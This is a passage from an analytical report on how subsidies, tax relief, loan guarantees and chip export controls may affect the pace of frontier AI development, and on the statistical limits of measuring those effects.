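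A subsidy could still make such a project larger. A 3 per cent subsidy spent entirely on extra compute raises a developer's compute by 3 per cent. With compute growing 3-fold a year, the developer reaches each level of compute about ten days sooner. If methods also improve 6-fold a year, it reaches each level of capability about four days sooner. The gain is smaller still if investors put in less because the government is paying.

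Without the discount, Sarvam's budget would have bought only 60 per cent as much computing time. At the same growth rates, the discount was equivalent to 5.6 months of growth in compute, or about two months of progress in capability. The true gain is probably smaller, because a company that can raise $300 million could have paid full price. Sarvam now runs other developers' models for customers on chips it obtained without government support.

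Public money would cover a third of the €30 billion planned for the gigafactories, enough to bring a project forward by seven months to a year if investors were not yet ready to pay for it alone. But the selection of sites is already more than a year behind schedule, so a company that waited for the programme may have lost more time than the subsidy will save.

### Tax relief and loan guarantees for American data centres

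Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have happened there without it. That is far above the 2 to 25 per cent Bartik found for typical incentives, perhaps because a data centre needs few local workers or customers and can easily be built elsewhere. So most of these data centres would probably have been built in other states without the exemption, and attracting them to Virginia would not speed up American AI.

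In October 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit is now 35 per cent, so covering all of the $725 billion would cost about $254 billion a year, most of it for projects the companies had already planned. The credit might not lead to many more chips either, because if Nvidia is sold out, customers can only bid up prices or take chips from one another until factories expand.

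A loan guarantee costs the government less at first, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults. Suppose a guarantee lowers the interest on a $10 billion loan from 9 per cent to 6. The borrower saves $300 million a year, or $1.5 billion over five years. If the loan covers the whole cost of the project, this is like a 15 per cent subsidy. That is enough to bring a marginal project forward by about five months if the ratio grows 1.5-fold a year. Amazon can already borrow cheaply, so the guarantee would help it much less than a young cloud company with a single large customer.

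In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for data-centre financing. After an outcry, she withdrew the suggestion, and chief executive Sam Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. OpenAI's plans therefore did not appear to depend on guarantees, although after the outcry the company had little choice but to say it did not want them.

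By 2026 the debate had partly reversed, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* describes proposals for the federal government to own part of AI companies or share in their profits. President Trump said he had discussed such partnerships with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is unlikely to expect a share of the profits in return for money that the companies can easily get elsewhere.

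### Power, land and guaranteed purchases

A government may have more influence over a data centre through the things that investors cannot buy. The investor who writes as investinginai, in *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?*, proposes that the government offer developers federal land, faster energy permits, grid access and security clearances in exchange for shares. This is an opinion piece without data, but the argument about timing is sound. A data centre opens when the last of its essential inputs arrives:

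opening date = max(chips, building, power).

If a data center's chips will arrive in 12 months, its building will be ready in 18 and its grid connection in 36, extra money for chips won't make it open any sooner. Cutting the wait for power to 24 months would let it open a year earlier, and may cost the government very little.

Speeding up access to power and permits is the best argument that governments can change the pace of frontier AI even though investors have plenty of money. It applies only where power or permits are the last thing a data centre needs, and developers have ways around the delay. xAI used gas turbines at its Memphis data centre while it waited for enough power from the grid. Other companies can move to a state or country with spare electricity, which is one reason the Gulf attracts them. A faster permit then saves only the difference between waiting for the grid and using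 the next best option, which may be a few months instead of a year.

Guaranteed purchases can help new data-centre companies borrow money. These companies often need loans before they have customers, and lenders want to know who will pay for the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer" that will make private investment less risky. Such a contract can determine whether a project goes ahead even if it covers only part of the cost. DARPA's purchases similarly kept Thinking Machines in business.

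The EU's guarantee to buy computing time from the winning bidders could matter because, unlike Microsoft, the bidders cannot fill a data centre with their own work. But the guarantee is useful to lenders only if they trust it, and with most of the €10 billion not yet committed, bidders cannot borrow much against it. The winning bids should show how important the guarantee is. If losing bidders build the same data centres on the same schedule anyway, it made little difference.

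## How far the cases support causal claims

Companies that lose the bidding for the EU's gigafactories may show what happens to a planned data centre without public money. Few of the other policies allow such a direct comparison. The table shows what analysts compared in each of the nine cases and how far along the causal chain they found an effect. The chain runs from the supply of chips or money, through developers' projects, to model capabilities.

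| Policy | Outcome measured | Comparison group | Main rival explanation | Link at which an effect is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 dual-use rule and 2015 supercomputer chip ban | Imports, research spending and patents; date of the Tianhe-2 upgrade | Importers of goods dropped from the rule; the original upgrade plan | The two groups of importers differed in other ways; Intel's chip might have been late | Supply and projects |
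| 2022 and 2023 chip controls | Capability gap in months | American models | Chinese developers would have trailed anyway | Supply |
| Chip controls, as they affected DeepSeek | Training cost, methods, release dates | None, only the general trend in efficiency | DeepSeek would have used most of the methods anyway | Projects (their design, not their timing) |
| Chipmaking controls and Chinese subsidies | Huawei's chip output | Older chips and uncontrolled tools | Each policy hides the effect of the other | Supply |
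| H20 and H200 reversals | Chips delivered | The same buyers before and after | Beijing's own limits on imports | Supply, for the ban only |
| November 2026 rental rule | Simulated compute delay, reported delays to models | A simulated world without the rule | Safeguards against distillation | None yet |
| Government AI programmes, 1970s to 1990s | Working systems, research output | None for the AI programmes | Commercial computers improved anyway | Projects |
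| CHIPS Act | Jobs, factory openings | Counties with few or no chip jobs | The worldwide chip shortage | None firmly |
| Public money for AI developers | Software products, subsidised models | Firms whose police contracts came with little data | Private investors would have paid | Projects, for facial recognition |

No one has shown an effect on the capability of frontier models in any of these cases. The best comparison groups come from machine importers and facial-recognition firms, because those industries have hundreds or thousands of companies and a policy reached only some of them. A control on AI chips reaches all of China's leading developers at once, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison.

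The problem also arises outside AI. Liu and colleagues cite a survey by Mohr and Trebesch that describes the effects of export controls on target countries as severely understudied. They give three reasons: controls usually cover a few specialised products with no obvious comparable products, targets such as North Korea and Iran publish little data, and progress in military technology is hard to observe.

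### Obstacles that recur

Buyers often stockpile before a rule takes effect, as China did when it obtained 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single month. Suppose they normally buy 100 units a month but buy 30 of next month's units early. Purchases then appear to fall by 46 per cent, from 130 the month before the rule to 70 the month after, although the buyers end up with the same number of units. Analysts can avoid this error by ending the "before" period ahead of the first credible news of the rule, which can come long before the rule itself. Tang and Tran describe growing congressional interest in January 2026 in restricting remote access, ten months before BIS acted.

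Governments also write rules in response to the progress they want to influence. The National Law Review describes the November 2026 rule as responding specifically to the growth of renting in Southeast Asia. If Washington tightens controls whenever Chinese developers do well, strict controls and strong Chinese models will appear together even if the controls slow those developers down. The target government responds too. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Nigmatulina in which sanctioned Russian firms did better after 2014 because their government subsidised them. Comparing those firms with unsanctioned ones measures the combined effect of the sanctions and the subsidies.

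A policy can also affect the comparison group. DeepSeek published its methods and American firms adapted them, so any improvement DeepSeek made because chips were scarce also helped the developers it is compared with. Similarly, according to Alfaro and co-authors, whom Liu and colleagues cite, China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth export quotas spurred innovation worldwide in industries that use those metals. Chips denied to China can also go to American developers, which widens the gap without slowing anyone in China.

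With so few developers, the timing of one company's release can look like a national trend. In Epoch AI's scores, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the first Chinese model to match four American ones. If Alibaba had released it a month later, China would have appeared to take a month longer to match each of the four.

Secrecy among supercomputer owners is a problem mainly if it changes when the policy does. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese AI supercomputers to their database for 2021 and 2022, then more again for 2024. They think American sanctions made owners more secretive, but that the database still covered between 10 and 20 per cent of the total performance of Chinese AI supercomputers throughout. This is reassuring about the long-run trend but less so for a before-and-after comparison, because a drop in coverage from 20 to 10 per cent would halve China's measured compute even if its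 actual compute stayed the same.

People who comment on whether the controls work usually have a stake in the answer. Liu and colleagues quote a US commerce secretary saying the controls were working, and the head of the chip designer Arm saying they forced rival industries to mature. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it claimed rough parity with the best American models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrasts this with a joint American and British government assessment that put the model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot and the governments both had an interest in the result, but the governments at least ran their own tests.

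### How small a change the data could reveal

Even with honest witnesses and complete data, a real change in the capability gap could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of the size of that variation. For each American model that set a new record, the table shows how long a Chinese model took to score at least as high, or within one point. It leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro because Epoch AI gives one score to two versions released four months apart.

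| American model | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | 3.0 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 (July 2025) | 4.0 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical reading lies from the average, is 3.5 months. Without GPT-4 it is only 1.3.

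Suppose an analyst has n independent readings before a policy and n after it. The smallest change the analyst can reliably detect is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers from the normal distribution. The first, 1.96, limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The second, 0.84, gives the analyst an 80 per cent chance of noticing a change of that size if it is real.

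| Standard deviation in months | Four readings before and four after | Eight before and eight after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (without GPT-4) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 (round figure) | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 3.5 (all eight readings) | 6.9 | 4.9 |

These figures are too low because they were calculated as if the standard deviation were known. Estimating it from only eight readings raises the 2.8 to about 3.4, and the 6.9 months in the last row to more than 8.

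The readings are not independent either, since four of them depend on the same Chinese model. If every pair of the four readings on each side has a correlation of 0.5, the four provide as much information as 1.6 independent readings. With a standard deviation of three months, the smallest detectable change then rises from 5.9 months to 9.4. *Synthetic Design* (2021), a paper on planning experiments, describes independence between periods as unrealistic in many time series.

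GPT-4 is the only record model in the table from 2023, before the chip shortage became a constraint. Dropping it as an outlier would reduce the standard deviation but leave nothing to compare the later models with. If it is kept, the shortage appears to have shortened China's lag by nine months, because the lag averaged only 4.6 months for the other seven models.

Standard software would not warn the analyst about this. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a policy with no effect and compared a few affected units with 100 unaffected ones. A test that should wrongly detect an effect 5 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time with one affected unit and 16 per cent with four. With one affected unit, the usual formula puts that unit's random variation at zero, because a single reading always equals its own average.

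Most of the effects estimated for these policies are below the detectable size. The rental rule might delay Chinese capability by 1.6 months, and Beijing's refusal of H200s might delay it by about two. To detect a delay of 1.6 months, an analyst would need 11 readings before the rule and the same number after it at the smaller standard deviation, or about 75 before and after at the larger. The eight American models in the table came out over two years. At that rate, collecting the readings after the rule would take nearly three years in the first case and nearly 19 in the second. Only an effect of around seven months, close to the largest the chip controls could have had, would show up in a handful of readings.

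A steady gap is weak evidence that a policy did nothing. The same caution applies to CSIS's finding that export controls did not harm innovation at American chip companies, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as covering thirty firms. If CSIS had split them evenly into two groups, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about one standard deviation. Research spending varies a lot between chip companies, so moderate harm could easily go unnoticed.

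Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, citing DeepSeek as a developer that adapted to its limits instead of being held back by them. But DeepSeek's success does not show how much sooner it would have released its model with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

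### Too few countries for a synthetic control

A synthetic control for China would face the same shortage of data. Analysts usually judge such an estimate with a placebo test. They build a synthetic version of each other country as if it had been the one affected, then check whether China departs from its synthetic version by more than the others depart from theirs. If China ranks first among N countries, the p-value (the probability of such a result by chance) is 1/N.

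The placebo test for synthetic controls cannot reach the 5 per cent level with fewer than 20 units, meaning one treated unit and 19 controls, however large the effect (Lei and Sudijono, *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, 2024; *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls*, 2023). If six countries have AI developers worth comparing, the smallest possible p-value is 17 per cent.

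Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two units at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of units. They applied it to a well-known study of California's 1988 tobacco tax, which used data from 39 states. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.026, or 1/39, and theirs gave 0.024.

Their test still assumes that every unit was equally likely to get the policy. When they checked this assumption for California, they found that the result could lose its statistical significance if some states were about 1.4 times as likely as the average to pass the tax. The assumption fails for AI chips, because Washington was far more likely to restrict exports to China than to France or Canada. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) likewise notes that placebo tests become invalid when the affected unit is unlike the others.

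Alvarez and colleagues describe two ways to judge uncertainty when only one unit, such as a country, is affected. The analyst can use data from other units, which usually requires many of them, or from the affected unit's own past, which requires a long and stable record. China has few comparable countries, and Epoch AI's scores begin after the first chip rule, so they provide no record from before it. Better statistics cannot make up for both gaps. Specialists have not settled on a best method even for easier cases, according to *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (2023).

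### What simulations can and cannot establish

For a rule like the one on rented computing power, a simulation may be the only estimate available for years. It can estimate the rule's effect before the rule has had time to work, and compare versions that no government has tried. ChinaTalk's result depends heavily on how much renting the rule will stop, so BIS's licensing records would improve the estimate more than another benchmark would.

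Analysts can check a model's assumptions by starting it at an earlier date, giving it only the information available then, and comparing its output with what happened. The Substrate's forecast of H200 imports failed this kind of test because of its assumption about Beijing. Analysts can also test one equation at a time. For example, the simple formula that converts compute into capability overestimates the measured gap when applied to IFP's compute figures.

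Agreement between two models is a weaker check when they share data, as modellers often do. ChinaTalk, for example, counts overseas capacity from Epoch AI's records of individual sites, so an error in those records would bias both organisations' estimates in the same direction.

A simulated range shows only how a model's output varies when the analyst varies the inputs, so it is not a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples, provided its statistical assumptions hold. Suppose a modeller assumes that the rental rule stops between 20 and 80 per cent of renting, and that each 10 percentage points cause one month of delay. The model will give a range of two to eight months however many times it is run. If BIS grants nearly every licence and the rule stops only 5 per cent of renting, the true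 delay is half a month, far below the range.

ChinaTalk describes its figures for Chinese compute as "illustrative, not gospel". Part of the drop in its estimate of the rented share came from switching to a new model, and a range calculated within one model doesn't include uncertainty about which model to use.

### Comparing Chinese developers after November 2026

The rental rule offers a better comparison than earlier chip controls because Chinese developers depend on rented chips to different degrees. Researchers could estimate

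L(i) = a + b × R(i) + e(i).

Here L(i) is how many months further developer i falls behind the American frontier between late 2026 and late 2027, and R(i) is the share of its training compute that it rented abroad before the rule. The term a covers whatever affects all Chinese developers equally, such as faster American progress, and e(i) covers everything else. If b is 4, a developer that rented half its training compute abroad falls two months further behind than one that rented none.

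Several details would decide whether b means anything:

- Researchers should measure R(i) at the end of 2025. Congress was discussing restrictions by January 2026, and a developer that expected them may have started to rent less.
- They should count computing power that other companies rent on a developer's behalf. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies.
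- The months from November 2026 to February 2027 belong to neither period, because existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule itself could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- ByteDance and Baidu need separate treatment. The same rule tightened controls on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers, and ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to both companies.

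The equation would also leave out any loss that all developers share. If Moonshot loses the clusters it rents abroad and bids up the price of chips in China, developers that never rented clusters will be worse off too, and b will understate the damage.

The small number of developers is the most serious limit. With two heavy renters and two light ones, there are six ways to choose which two count as heavy, so even if both heavy renters fall further behind than both light ones, the probability of that happening by chance is one in six. It falls to one in 20 with three of each and one in 70 with four of each. A study would therefore need at least six developers, and probably eight, which means including smaller companies than the four that appear in most news reports.

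Researchers could learn more from each developer by measuring the size and number of its training runs as well as its flagship models. These figures change sooner than the models do when a developer loses chips, and they vary less for unrelated reasons. Developers keep them secret, but some might share them with a trusted third party, or with investors who later publish averages.

BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. Comparing approved data centres with refused ones would be misleading, since BIS will presumably refuse the riskiest. Comparing quick approvals with slow ones may be better, if the time BIS takes depends more on its backlog than on the applicant. With 50 of each, the smallest detectable difference is 0.56 standard deviations, far smaller than any comparison of countries could detect. This would require BIS to release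 its records, at least to researchers.

### Forecasts registered in advance

Before 17 February 2027, forecasters could publish dated predictions of when each Chinese developer will release its next major model and how capable it will be, with one forecast for strict enforcement and another for no enforcement. This would make it harder to pick the most convenient benchmark afterwards or decide in hindsight that a model was late.

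The forecasts that assume no enforcement can serve as an estimate of what would have happened without it. They will probably be somewhat wrong, but the error for developers that rent little can be used to correct them. Suppose forecasters expect light renters to release in April and heavy renters in May, and the models actually arrive in May and August. The forecasts were one month too early for the first group and three months too early for the second, so the estimated effect of enforcement is two months. This assumes that nothing else delayed the heavy renters in particular. Anthropic's safeguards against distillation could have delayed them if heavy renters also use distillation more.

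### Grants near a cut-off

Programmes that hand out computing time could produce much stronger evidence about the effects of public money. Officials would only have to score every application and keep records of the ones they narrowly rejected. Researchers could then use Howell's method to compare how soon the narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants released a model. A lottery among borderline applications would be better still, because the winners would be chosen by chance rather than by strength.

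India's programme had approved 237 projects by August 2026, so a study of useful size is realistic. If winners were chosen by lottery and the time to a first release had a standard deviation of six months, 50 winners and 50 losers would be enough to detect an effect of 3.4 months (2.8 × 6 × √(2/50)). Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off score would take more applicants for the same precision, because researchers would also have to estimate how results change with the score.

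Some applicants who are denied a grant will buy the computing time themselves or find another sponsor. Researchers should still count them as unsuccessful applicants, because their ability to get computing time elsewhere shows what would have happened without the grant.
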